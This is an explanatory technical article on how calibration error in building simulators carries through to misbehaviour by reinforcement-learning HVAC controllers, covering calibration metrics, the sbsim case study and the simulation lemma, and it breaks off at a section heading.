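# How simulator calibration error turns into misbehavior in deployed learned controllers

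## How controllers are trained in building simulators and where error enters

A learned controller is a program that runs equipment by a rule, called a policy, that a computer found through training. The policy takes what the controller observes and returns its next action. A conventional, rule-based controller instead follows schedules and if-then rules that an engineer wrote. In buildings, the equipment is mainly heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), sometimes with a battery and solar panels. The usual training method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a computer tries actions, gets a number (the reward) after each one, and shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over time.

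Most of this trial and error happens in a simulator, a computer model of the building and its equipment. Engineers calibrate the simulator by adjusting its parameters until its outputs closely match measurements. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes tolerances for the remaining mismatch. Some of this calibration error always remains, and the harm it does depends largely on what the policy learned from it.

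### What the controller decides, and for what reward

Large buildings have layered control systems. A local loop holds one quantity at a target, called a setpoint, for instance by opening a hot-water valve until the supply air is warm enough. A supervisory layer above the loops chooses the setpoints. Reinforcement learning (RL) can be used at either level. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) lists four places to use it, ranging from tuning a loop's gains to choosing setpoints. *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023) recommends the supervisory level, because RL is most useful when the benefit of a decision comes hours later. It also cites a simulation study in which a good set of conventional rules did as well as RL at simply saving energy.

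In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020) ran a controller in a test building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Every fifteen minutes, it set the temperature and flow rate of the supply air and how fast the battery charged or discharged. Electricity cost 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus another 1.20 dollars between 4 and 9 pm, and the room had to stay between 21 and 24 °C during the working day. A good policy for that tariff fills the battery before 4 pm and draws on it afterwards.

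The reward has to fold comfort and energy into one number. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a controller for a family house in Madrid with this reward at each time step $t$:

$$r_t = -\left[\, w\,a\,\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+D}} + (1-w)\,b\,D \,\right]$$

Here $P$ is the heat pump's power draw at that step and $D$ is the average number of degrees by which the rooms lie outside their comfort band. Both terms are penalties. The weight $w$ balances them, and the team set it to 0.75, which favours saving energy. The factors $a$ and $b$ scale watts and degrees to a similar size. The square root reduces the energy penalty when the house is uncomfortable. When rooms are 3 °C outside the band on average, the penalty for a given power draw is halved, so the policy is penalised less for using power to bring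 them back.

RL maximises the discounted sum of future rewards, $G_t=\sum_{k}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$, with $\gamma$ usually a little below 1, so a policy can learn to preheat, accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later. The simulator must therefore correctly predict an action's effects several hours ahead.

### One training cycle

In the Madrid project a cycle ran as follows.

1. The policy, a neural network, received the time, the weather, the temperature, humidity and setpoint of each zone, and the heat pump's outlet temperature and power draw.
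2. It returned a water temperature for the heat pump and a valve position for every floor circuit.
3. EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, computed the next thirty minutes: how the floor warmed, how much heat the walls lost, what the heat pump consumed.
4. The training program worked out the reward. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the long-run reward of an action in a given state, and the program adjusted the policy towards actions that the critic rated higher.
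5. The loop started again from the new state.

Manjavacas and colleagues trained the policy on 200 simulated heating seasons, each running from mid-November to mid-March. A season has roughly 5,800 control steps, so the policy made over a million decisions during training. The team added random disturbances to the weather and changed the setpoints at random so that the policy would not memorise one winter. They tested it every ten seasons, kept the best version, and installed it in the occupied house in March 2026 with no further training there.

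The policy learned only from outcomes simulated in EnergyPlus, and the team chose which version to deploy by its score in the same simulator. Neither step used the real house.

### Why not train in the building?

Training for 200 heating seasons in the real house would have taken 200 years. Nagy and colleagues estimate that RL often needs years of data, while a few days or weeks of data are enough to calibrate the model for model predictive control (MPC), a rival method that plans ahead with an explicit model at every step. Occupants would also have to live with the policy's experiments during training. Prakash and colleagues cite discomfort and equipment damage as the reasons not to run an untrained controller in a building.

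Historical building records are plentiful, but they mostly show one controller doing the same things. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) offers six years of data from 11 North American buildings, and all the actions in it follow each building's existing policy. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how this limitation affected a project by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane. The team had no accurate simulator of its chiller plants, so it began with less than a year of plant records. The existing controller was deterministic, and many of its settings never changed. Networks trained on those records predicted well, but often without using the actions, because the plant's state was enough to guess what came next. Those networks were therefore useless for choosing between actions. The team got better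 data by letting its own controller run the plant, which produced about 300 samples a day.

### Three kinds of simulator

Detailed physics simulators, such as EnergyPlus and models written in the Modelica language, solve equations for conduction, convection and radiation through the building's actual geometry. Because physical laws constrain them, they can give sensible predictions for conditions that nobody has measured. But they need many parameters, and Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, call them notoriously hard to calibrate. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) objects that making a detailed simulator for each building brings back the engineering labour that RL is supposed to save.

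An RC model shrinks the building to an electrical analogy, with resistances for insulation and capacitances for heat storage. The smallest version has one of each:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_o - T}{R} + \dot Q_{hvac} + \dot Q_{int} + \dot Q_{sol}$$

The resistance $R$ and the capacitance $C$ determine how quickly the room temperature $T$ moves towards the outdoor temperature $T_o$, while the HVAC system, the occupants and their appliances, and the sun add heat. Engineers fit $R$ and $C$ to measurements. According to Di Natale and colleagues, models with one or two capacitances usually work better than more elaborate networks, because good values for more parameters are hard to find.

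The third option is to learn the simulator from data. This takes little knowledge of the building and can fit the records very closely, but a close fit is a poor guide to the action response, which is how a simulator's outputs change when the controller's action changes. In the comparison by Di Natale and colleagues, a standard recurrent neural network fitted its training data better than an RC model did, yet it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on. In *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control*, Jiang and Dong (2024) built two learned models of the same simulated house, one unconstrained and one with a structure that forces cooling to lower the temperature, and optimised the cooling against each. The unconstrained model was slightly more accurate, but its controller produced 89 degree-hours of discomfort (equivalent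 to one degree too warm for 89 hours), against 0.57 for the other. The controllers were tested in EnergyPlus and planned with their models instead of learning by RL, but an RL policy trained in the faulty model would have learned from the same wrong response.

Some simulators combine these approaches. Goldfeder and Sipple (2023), in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, tuned a simplified physical simulator to data from a two-storey office-scale building. After tuning, its temperatures drifted just over half a degree from the real ones in six hours. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026) also takes a hybrid approach, citing the difficulty of configuring EnergyPlus and running it at scale.

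### Where the errors sit

Calibration targets wrong parameter values, such as an $R$ that is too high or window solar gain that is too low, but it cannot supply physics that the model lacks. In the Madrid house, Manjavacas and colleagues found indoor humidity levels that their simulator never produced, and traced them to showers taken with the bathroom door open. They had to extend the model to let moisture spread between rooms. The simulator also missed how people react to a slow underfloor system. Real occupants who felt no change turned the thermostat again, which simulated occupants had never done.

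Error also enters through equipment, because simulators tend to assume that it carries out every command. A real air handler may lack the capacity to reach its setpoint. Prakash and colleagues connected one controller to a real battery and to an ideal model of it that always charged at the commanded rate. Over 24 hours, the energy bill with the real battery was more than double the bill with the model. The direction of the effect is plausible, but one day is little evidence for its size. Communication can also fail. In Madrid, where the controller made a decision every half hour, a valve relay that lost its Wi-Fi connection could stay in the wrong position until the next decision. The one or two minutes that the valves took to move hardly mattered over that interval.

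A policy can receive wrong or missing inputs even when the thermal model is perfect. Luo and colleagues saw temperature sensors drift and then jump when technicians recalibrated them. The first Madrid policies relied on diffuse sunlight and the temperature of the water returning to the heat pump, but the house had no sensor for either, so the team retrained the policies without them. Inputs can also be in the wrong units. A policy trained in Celsius that receives Fahrenheit readings treats a comfortable 21 °C room as if it were 70 °C.

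Finally, a simulator may be accurate only for the conditions in its calibration data. Di Natale and colleagues point out that even years of records contain almost nothing about heating in summer, because people heat in winter and cool in summer. Buildings also change after calibration. Chillers foul over months and recover when cleaned. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey of particle-accelerator control, makes the same distinction between a model that was wrong from the start and a machine that drifts while its simulator is not updated.

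### How an error becomes misbehavior

The RC equation is enough to show how the same mistake can have two quite different effects. If a room starts at 22 °C with the heating off, 2 °C outdoors, no sun and nobody in it, its temperature after $t$ hours is $2 + 20\,e^{-t/\tau}$, where the time constant $\tau = RC$ measures how long the room holds its heat. In this example, electricity is expensive from 4 to 9 pm and the room must not fall below 20 °C.

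Suppose the simulator has $\tau = 30$ hours and the real room has 50. In the simulator, an unheated room drops below 20 °C after little more than three hours, so the policy learns to buy heat at the peak price. The real room would have stayed above 20 °C without heating for all five hours, ending at 20.1 °C. The policy is optimal for the simulated room, but in the real one it makes the bill too high, and the occupants notice nothing.

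With the numbers swapped, the simulated room stays comfortable until nine o'clock even without heating after four, so the policy learns to switch the heating off at four. The real room falls below 20 °C at about ten past seven and reaches 18.9 °C by nine. This time the policy earned its high training score from the simulator's error, through an action that does not work in the real room, which is called simulator exploitation. It involves no intent, because the training program keeps whatever behavior scores well, even if that behavior relies on stored heat that the real room does not have.

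Much cruder exploits are possible. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a hotel cooling simulator that looks up the seven most similar moments in the building's records. The old controller had opened the valve when a room got hot, so hot rooms coincide with open valves in those records. On some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of opening the valve. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use tended to fall as the chilled-water valve opened. A policy trained in this simulator would have learned to open the valve to save energy. The team caught the fault with a fidelity test and added a constraint on the sign of the response.

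The project by Ali and colleagues also shows how a policy can fail when it reaches states that it wasn't trained on or that the simulator has no data for. Policies trained from scratch moved away from the recorded operation into states the simulator had no data for, and in one run the critic's predictions reached −34,000. Every remedy that worked pulled the policy back towards the recorded data, where, as Ali and colleagues observe, a simulator is unnecessary. They abandoned the simulator and now train on the records directly. A deployed policy can also reach unfamiliar states without exploiting simulator errors, when it is poorly matched to a building and lets it drift to temperatures that never came up in training.

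All of these are transfer failures, meaning any loss of performance between simulator and building. Repairing the simulator and scoring the same policy again can distinguish exploitation from the other failures. The policy that relied on heat storage that existed only in the simulator does much worse after the repair, while the policy that bought unnecessary peak heat does no worse, although a better policy now exists. Because a repair that makes the simulated building leakier raises the bill under any controller, the test also needs a rule-based controller as a baseline. A much larger loss for the learned policy than for the baseline is a sign of exploitation.

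Correcting the simulator does not fix a badly chosen reward. Ali and colleagues considered giving their policy a bonus for using less energy than a target, but set it to zero because the policy could earn it by keeping a valve permanently closed while the rooms overheated. The policy would have learned this just as readily in a perfect simulator or in the hotel itself, so the remedy is to rewrite the reward. The room that cooled to 18.9 °C is a different case, because the error there was in the simulator's physics and the reward was fine.

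Simulator error is easily blamed for differences in behavior that chance in training could also produce. Prakash and colleagues trained one controller on calibrated data and another on data in which only the supply fan's power, typically about 8.5 percent of the building's load, was uncalibrated. Given the same live readings, the two controllers chose supply air temperatures that differed by 3.87 °C on average, and the team concluded that flawed training data had the largest effect of anything it tested. But two controllers trained on identical data with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, differed by 4.28 °C. The fan error did produce larger gaps than the change of seed in air flow (0.082 versus 0.06 kilograms per second) and battery power (189 versus 163 watts). Each comparison used only one pair of controllers, however, so chance could account for most of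 the gaps attributed to the fan error. Attributing a change in behavior to simulator error requires training with several seeds on both the calibrated and the uncalibrated data.

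## Calibration standards and what their tolerances measure

Engineers judge a calibrated simulator mainly by two percentages. The coefficient of variation of the root mean square error, CV(RMSE), describes how far individual predictions stray from the measurements. The normalised mean bias error, NMBE, describes whether the predictions run high or low overall. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, write them as

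$$\text{CV(RMSE)} = \frac{100\%}{\bar y}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{n-p}} \qquad\qquad \text{NMBE} = 100\%\times\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)}{(n-p)\,\bar y}$$

where $y_t$ is a measured value, $\hat y_t$ the simulated one, $\bar y$ the mean of the measured values and $n$ their number. The correction $p$ stands for the number of adjustable parameters, which Jadhav and Liu set to 1. Squaring makes large misses count for more in CV(RMSE) and stops errors of opposite sign from cancelling. In NMBE they do cancel.

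Here are six hours of a building's electricity use in kilowatt-hours, with the predictions of two invented simulators:

| Hour | Measured | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| 4 | 30 | 22 | 28 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 14 |

The measured mean is 20. Simulator A's errors are −2, −2, −2, 8, 0 and −2, which add up to zero, so its NMBE is 0 percent. Their squares add up to 80. Dividing by 5 gives 16, and the square root of that is 4. Dividing 4 by the mean gives a CV(RMSE) of 20 percent. Simulator B is 2 too low in every hour. Its CV(RMSE) is lower, at 11 percent, but its NMBE is 12 percent.

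ASHRAE Guideline 14 allows a CV(RMSE) of up to 30 percent and an NMBE within ±10 percent for hourly data. Simulator A meets these limits and simulator B does not, even though A misses the peak by 8 kilowatt-hours and B by only 2. A is the better simulator for totaling a year's energy use, because its errors cancel while B's shortfall accumulates. But B would probably be better for training a controller to keep consumption down at the peak.

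On a short series, a small difference in convention can change whether a simulator passes. If the divisor were 6 instead of 5, B's NMBE would be exactly 10 percent and B would pass too. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the choice hardly matters. *Validation of Calibrated Energy Models* catalogues mistakes in published calibrations, including indices given without a formula or with a wrong one. The most common mistake is a correct formula under the wrong name. Signs can be wrong too. By the formula above, a simulator that predicts too much has a negative NMBE, but Jadhav and Liu report positive values and describe them as over-prediction.

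### The limits in use

The Guideline 14 limits are tighter for monthly data, 15 percent for CV(RMSE) and 5 percent for NMBE, because many hourly errors cancel within a month. Ding, Cerpa and Du (2023), in *Exploring Deep Reinforcement Learning for Holistic Smart Building Control*, quote the hourly and monthly limits from the 2002 edition. Jadhav and Liu quote the hourly limits from the 2014 edition. They note that a 2023 edition has superseded it, but use the 2014 edition for consistency with most published studies of this kind.

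It is hard to establish whether the 2023 edition kept the four numbers, because the summary of its contents (ASHRAE, 2023) does not include them and the addendum approved in October 2025 (ASHRAE, 2025) changes only the title, purpose and scope. The numbers are therefore best cited to the 2002 and 2014 editions.

The US Federal Energy Management Program (FEMP) uses the same limits in its guidelines. The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) no longer sets any. *Recent acceptable calibration tolerance in IPMVP*, a reply to a student from the protocol's publisher, EVO, confirms that the 2002 edition was the last to include them and refers users to ASHRAE and FEMP. The hourly limits usually quoted from that edition are stricter than FEMP's, at 20 percent for CV(RMSE) and 5 percent for bias.

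### Made for counting savings

ASHRAE says Guideline 14 is meant to help people reliably measure and verify the energy, demand and water savings of conservation projects. It covers calibrated simulation and two other approaches, which use measurements of the whole building or of the equipment that changed.

A simulator is useful here because nobody can measure what a building would have used without its retrofit. Engineers calibrate the simulator to the old building, run it with the weather that followed the retrofit, and subtract the metered consumption from the result. Any bias in the simulator therefore changes the estimated saving. If the old building would have used 100 units and the new one uses 90, a simulator that runs 5 percent low predicts 95, and the estimated saving is 5 units instead of 10. An error in the hour when energy was used doesn't change the total, so it makes sense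 for the guideline to be much stricter about bias than about hourly scatter.

The limits also give an owner and a contractor a common minimum, so they don't have to argue over every model from scratch. ASHRAE describes its guidelines as voluntary and "not definitive", and neither the purpose nor the scope of this one mentions training a controller. If a simulator meets the guideline but is poorly suited to training, the guideline is not at fault.

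Researchers who train controllers have borrowed the limits anyway, partly because they have no others. Ding and colleagues trained an RL controller, OCTOPUS, to run the HVAC, lights, blinds and windows of a campus building in Merced, California. They spent nearly a month calibrating an EnergyPlus model of the building with data from February to May. The model's CV(RMSE) was 4.4 to 5.3 percent for hourly room temperature and 12.33 percent for monthly energy use. The energy figure is within the limit of 15 percent, but it rests on only four values because they had only monthly energy data.

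They then tested the controller in simulations of January and July, which were outside the calibration period, using weather from Merced and Chicago. It used 14.26 percent less energy on average than a rule-based controller. Both controllers ran in the same simulator, so an error that affects them equally largely cancels out of the comparison, but an error in the effect of an action that only one of them takes does not. In July, 6.4 percentage points of the saving came from opening the windows, which the rule-based controller kept closed. The calibration figures, which compare room temperatures and monthly energy, do not test how the simulated building responds to an open window.

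### Percentages of a temperature

The hourly limit places almost no constraint on errors in room temperature. Thirty percent of 22 °C is 6.6 °C, so a simulator could be off by that much in a typical hour and still meet the limit for scatter. The percentage also depends on the temperature scale. An error of 6.6 °C is 30 percent of the mean in Celsius, about 17 percent in Fahrenheit and 2.2 percent in kelvin. Energy has a true zero, so 30 percent of a building's consumption is the same amount in any unit. The zeros of Celsius and Fahrenheit are conventions, and absolute zero is too far below room temperature to be a useful reference.

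The apparently low temperature errors for OCTOPUS are open to the same doubt, because the table of errors does not give the temperature scale. A five percent error at 22 °C is 1.1 °C if the team calculated it in Celsius and 2 °C if it used Fahrenheit, the scale of its setpoints.

A simulator with no physics in it can meet the calibration tolerances. Suppose the room in the Berkeley test building stayed within its band of 21 to 24 °C, and a program predicted 22.5 °C for every working hour regardless of weather, heating or cooling. Its error would never exceed 1.5 °C, so neither its CV(RMSE) nor its NMBE could exceed about 7 percent. A policy trained on that program would learn to switch off the heating and cooling, because the simulated room would stay comfortable without using any energy.

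Jadhav and Liu's simulator shows a milder version of the problem in real data. It models the water that cools Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and predicts the water's temperature when it returns from the machine. The simulator uses a heat capacity of 3,500 joules per kilogram per degree, while the facility's records use 3,709, so it overstates the warming by about 6 percent. But the CV(RMSE) is only 2.0 to 2.7 percent, because it divides the error by the full water temperature rather than by the warming. The error reaches 0.9 °C in the worst of three loops.

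The gap between the two constants is a weak test of the model, though Jadhav and Liu treat it as a genuine one. They fed the simulator heat loads that the facility had calculated from the water temperatures using its own constant, so the loads were not independent measurements. Running that calculation backwards with a different constant mostly returns the ratio of the two constants.

### What a good fit leaves open

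Calibration data come from a building under its old controller, so a good fit shows how well the simulator reproduces the building's behaviour under that controller. At Frontier, the pumps ran at roughly fixed speeds, moving about 200 kilograms of water per second in winter and 350 to 400 in summer. Jadhav and Liu optimised flow and water temperature together, using conventional optimisation rather than RL, and found that the plant could save 27.8 percent of its cooling energy. Their optimum cuts the average flow from 257 to 189 kilograms per second and raises the supply water temperature by 2.5 °C.

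All of that energy goes into pumps and cooling-tower fans, and the validation deliberately left both out. It gave the simulator the measured flow, heat load and supply temperature, and checked only the temperature of the returning water. The simulator assumes that pump power rises with the cube of the flow, so half the flow takes an eighth of the power. Static pressure, valves and motor losses can lower the exponent. If it were 2, half the flow would take a quarter of the power, twice as much as predicted. Jadhav and Liu examined how the savings change for exponents between 2 and 3. But because a CV(RMSE) of 2.7 percent on water temperature is no evidence about the exponent, it is very little evidence about the saving.

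A model can fit the data well even if its action response has the wrong sign, as happened with the neural network that predicted a warmer room with the cooling on. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* reports the same fault in another recurrent network, in a comparison based on a six-storey building in Syracuse, New York. Finding such faults requires separate tests of the action response, in which someone deliberately changes the action.

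The tolerances can also miss timing errors, especially with monthly data, because a monthly total doesn't show when demand peaks. A simulator that places all of a building's heating demand at noon instead of six in the morning can match every monthly bill for the year, but a controller trained on it would learn the wrong schedule for a time-varying tariff.

### Different parameters, same fit

Non-identifiability causes these failures. Several sets of parameters can fit the same data equally well, so we cannot tell from the data which set is right. This happens easily in the RC model of a room, which has a resistance $R$ and a heat capacity $C$.

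Take the room without sun or occupants and let the old controller hold it at a constant temperature $T_s$. Nothing is warming or cooling, so the left side of the RC equation, $C\,dT/dt$, is zero, and what remains is

$$\dot Q_{hvac} = \frac{T_s - T_o}{R}$$

The heat capacity $C$ has dropped out. With $R$ at 5 °C per kilowatt, a room at 22 °C needs 4 kilowatts when it is 2 °C outside, whether $C$ is 6 or 10 kilowatt-hours per degree. Both values would fit a year of perfect hourly measurements with a CV(RMSE) of zero. But these are the two rooms from the evening tariff example, and only the one with the larger capacity can go without heating from four until nine. The old controller never switched the heating off, so its records contain no data on how quickly the room cools without heating, which the new controller needs.

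Data from a night without heating have the opposite weakness. The temperature then follows $e^{-t/RC}$, so the measurements determine the product of $R$ and $C$ but not their separate values. Doubling $R$ and halving $C$ leaves the curve unchanged but halves the energy needed to keep the room warm. Estimating both parameters requires both kinds of data, and a real simulator has many more than two parameters.

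*Suitability of ASHRAE guideline 14 metrics for calibration*, a study published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provides some evidence for the standard measures. It compared errors in simulators' outputs with errors in their inputs, variable by variable, against a known building description. The two correlated well enough for the study to endorse CV(RMSE) and NMBE, though it also suggests alternatives. Across many calibrations, then, a better fit tends to go with more accurate parameters. This is a reason to prefer the better-fitting of two simulators, other things being equal, but it does not guarantee that any particular simulator's heat capacity is accurate.

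### The calibration of sbsim

Google's open-source building simulator, sbsim, is a useful case because its developers published the fitted parameters and a map of the remaining error. They measured that error in degrees, which avoids the problems with percentages.

The simulator divides each floor into a grid of small blocks and calculates the heat passing between neighbouring blocks in five-minute steps, with none passing through the ceilings. Because air currents are hard to calculate, it approximates them by randomly swapping air between blocks in the same zone. One technician set it up for a two-storey, 93,858-square-foot office in Mountain View, California, in under three hours, using floor plans and a list of the HVAC devices.

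To score a set of parameters, the program starts the simulator from the building's measured state, replays the HVAC settings that the building actually used, and compares the temperatures:

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left|T^{real}_{t,z}-T^{sim}_{t,z}\right|$$

This is the average error over $Z$ zones and $N$ steps. Because it takes the absolute value in every zone, a cold office cannot cancel a warm one. The calibration data ran from midnight at the start of Monday 10 July 2023 to midnight at the end of Wednesday 12 July. An automatic search tried 4,000 sets of parameters on the first two days, which took a week on 200 processors, and the third day served as the check. Goldfeder and Sipple (2024), in *Real-World Data and Calibrated Simulation Suite for Offline Training of Reinforcement Learning*, report these errors:

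| Period | Calibrated | Uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| First two days (used for tuning) | 0.717 °C | 1.971 °C |
| Third day (held back) | 0.566 °C | 1.618 °C |

An average error of 0.57 °C over a day is a respectable result for a simulator that takes three hours to set up. But the held-back day came right after the other two, in the same summer week. An earlier calibration shows how much testing under such similar conditions can understate a simulator's error. In 2023 Goldfeder and Sipple tuned sbsim on data from 1:40 to 7:40 a.m. for a 68,000-square-foot office. At the same hours the next day, the error was 0.63 °C. That afternoon it was 1.18 °C, and most of it was bias.

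The two calibrations also ended up with strikingly different buildings:

| Parameter | Search range | 68,000 sq ft office | 93,858 sq ft office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior convection (W/m²K) | 5–800 | 800 | 357 |
| Exterior wall conductivity (W/mK) | 0.01–1 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Interior wall conductivity (W/mK) | 5–800 | 780 | 5 |
| Interior wall density (kg/m³) | 0.5–1,500 | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| Interior wall heat capacity (J/kgK) | 500–1,500 | 500 | 1,499 |
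| Chance of swapping air | 0–1 | 1 | 0.003 |

The contrast alone proves little, because the offices are different and the error measures differ slightly. But the calibration gave the smaller office interior walls that are less dense than air and conduct heat better than copper. Judging by density times heat capacity, a cubic metre of the larger office's walls stores about 9,000 times as much heat per degree as a cubic metre of the smaller one's. Both papers call the fitted material properties plausible, which is hard to accept for the first column. Many values also lie at the edge of the search range, which usually means that a better fit lay outside the range and that these values were compensating for something missing elsewhere. Still, on its best day each simulator was within about 0.6 °C of its building. A policy that preheats or precools depends on the walls' heat storage, which the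 two calibrations set very differently.

In the larger office, the calibrated simulator still made the zones along the outer walls too cold after 24 simulated hours and the interior, at least on the first floor, too warm. Heat in the simulation was escaping through the façade too fast and moving through the building too slowly. The simulated temperatures also followed the daily rise and fall less closely than the real ones did. Goldfeder and Sipple suspect the cause is that this version did not model radiation, so it left out both the sun's heat and losses to the night sky. The search appears to have compensated by raising convection on the outer walls above what the weather would justify. Contributors have since added a radiation model.

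The calibration did not include energy use, a limitation Goldfeder and Sipple acknowledge. This matters because the reward penalizes energy cost and carbon emissions. In the simulator, a trained policy scored 8 percent better than the building's existing one, cutting electricity use and carbon emissions but burning more gas. Whether it would also do better in the real office depends on how accurately the simulator models the energy use of the boiler, fans and chillers, which nobody had compared with meter readings. Even with those readings, three July days would have been a poor test of the boiler. The lower bounds on the setpoints also keep the simulated plant from ever shutting down completely, a problem examined in an audit called *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026).

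*The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, the current description of sbsim, leaves the deployment of a trained policy to future work. When Goldfeder and Sipple planned such trials in 2023, they warned that RL agents are "prone to learning false patterns from the simulator". The cold perimeter could be a source of such a pattern. On a summer evening, the simulated outer offices lose heat faster than the real ones, so a policy could learn to cut the cooling early and rely on heat loss through the façade. In the real building, those offices would stay warm. The error is small on average, but nothing keeps it small under a policy that saves energy by relying on it.

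## Theory of how optimisation enlarges a small model error

A simulator that is slightly wrong at each step can be badly wrong about a whole day. In reinforcement learning theory, the simulation lemma describes how this error builds up. Training makes the problem worse because it searches through many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, which often performs worse in reality than in simulation. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

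### From one step to many

The theory treats a building as a set of states, and each action moves it to a next state with some probability. The value of a policy in a given state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Under this lemma, any policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in reality if every reward and transition probability in the model is close enough to the true one. This requirement is demanding, since in their version halving the tolerated error in the return requires a model four times as accurate.

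Later work uses a tidier form, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward of a step. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest transition error, which is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between real and simulated probabilities. With $V^\pi$ for the real value of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat V^\pi$ for its value in the simulator, the lemma is

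$$\left|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof looks one step ahead. Call the largest possible gap in value $\Delta$. In the current step, the reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$. The transition error puts $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states (the sum counts it twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus). No state is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this costs at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/2(1-\gamma)$ after discounting. From the next state onwards the gap is again at most $\Delta$, discounted by $\gamma$. Therefore

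$$\Delta \;\le\; \epsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma\Delta$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter to the policy, its horizon. A reward error adds up once over the horizon. A transition error grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon means more steps at which the simulator can go wrong and also more future reward to lose each time. Here are the figures for a transition error of 0.01, with perfect rewards:

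| | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.891 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 50 steps | 9.2 steps |
| Horizon in half-hour steps | 25 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Highest possible value | 50 | 9.17 |
| Error allowed by the lemma | 12.25 (24.5%) | 0.375 (4.1%) |
| Lobel and Parr's tighter limit | 9.84 (19.7%) | 0.36 (3.9%) |

With the longer horizon, if a simulator assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, its estimate of a policy's value could be off by a quarter of the highest possible value. An error of 0.01 in the reward would shift the estimate by at most 1 percent of that maximum at either discount factor. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes reward error as less severe than transition error. For a building, this suggests that errors in how the simulator models heat storage and loss matter more than small errors in the energy price.

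It also suggests a shorter horizon, but a policy that gives little weight to anything beyond the next four or five hours is unlikely to preheat in the morning for an evening when prices are high.

### Why the bound is a worst case

For very long horizons the lemma's formula gives impossible answers. At γ = 0.998 it allows an error of about 1,250, although no policy can be worth more than 500. Lobel and Parr trace this to the recursion in the proof, which lets the simulator misplace a fresh half percent of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track how much the real and simulated futures still overlap. After $t$ steps, at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ of the probability is still in the right place, and this leads to the tighter limit

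$$\left|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R+\dfrac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma+\gamma\,\epsilon_T/2}$$

The lemma's own formula is the same fraction with only $1-\gamma$ as the denominator. Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches the tighter limit exactly. It has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives nothing. The real system always stays in the good state, but the model includes a 0.5% chance per step of dropping permanently into the bad one. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the good state's value is therefore 40.16 in the model instead of 50.

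Few errors in a building simulator cause losses that large. A room that gets too cold at three o'clock can be warm again by evening, so the mistake doesn't eliminate all future reward. The bound also assumes that every state has the largest error and that all the errors shift the value in the same direction. Training a controller on one building model and testing it on another can show how far actual losses fall below the bound. The bound itself can't be tightened further, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements must therefore come from training simulators towards a different objective.

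The lemma has another limitation for buildings. Most of their simulators are deterministic, so they predict one temperature and not a spread of probabilities. If a simulator predicts 21.0 °C and the room reaches 21.1 °C, all the probability is in the wrong place and $\epsilon_T$ takes its highest value, 2. By this measure a tenth of a degree is as bad as ten degrees. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version for deterministic systems that measures the distance between the states instead. Its transition term is

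$$\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\;\epsilon_{dyn}$$

where $\epsilon_{dyn}$ is the largest one-step prediction error, and the three constants limit how sharply the reward ($L_r$), the next state ($L_f$) and the policy's action ($L_\pi$) can respond to a change in their inputs. The result holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1, meaning that a small deviation does not grow too quickly from step to step.

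This version gives too weak a guarantee for policies that use feedback, because its constants measure the size of a response but not its direction. A policy that heats harder when the room gets colder has a larger $L_\pi$ and therefore a worse guarantee, even though that response corrects the error in a real room.

### What training adds

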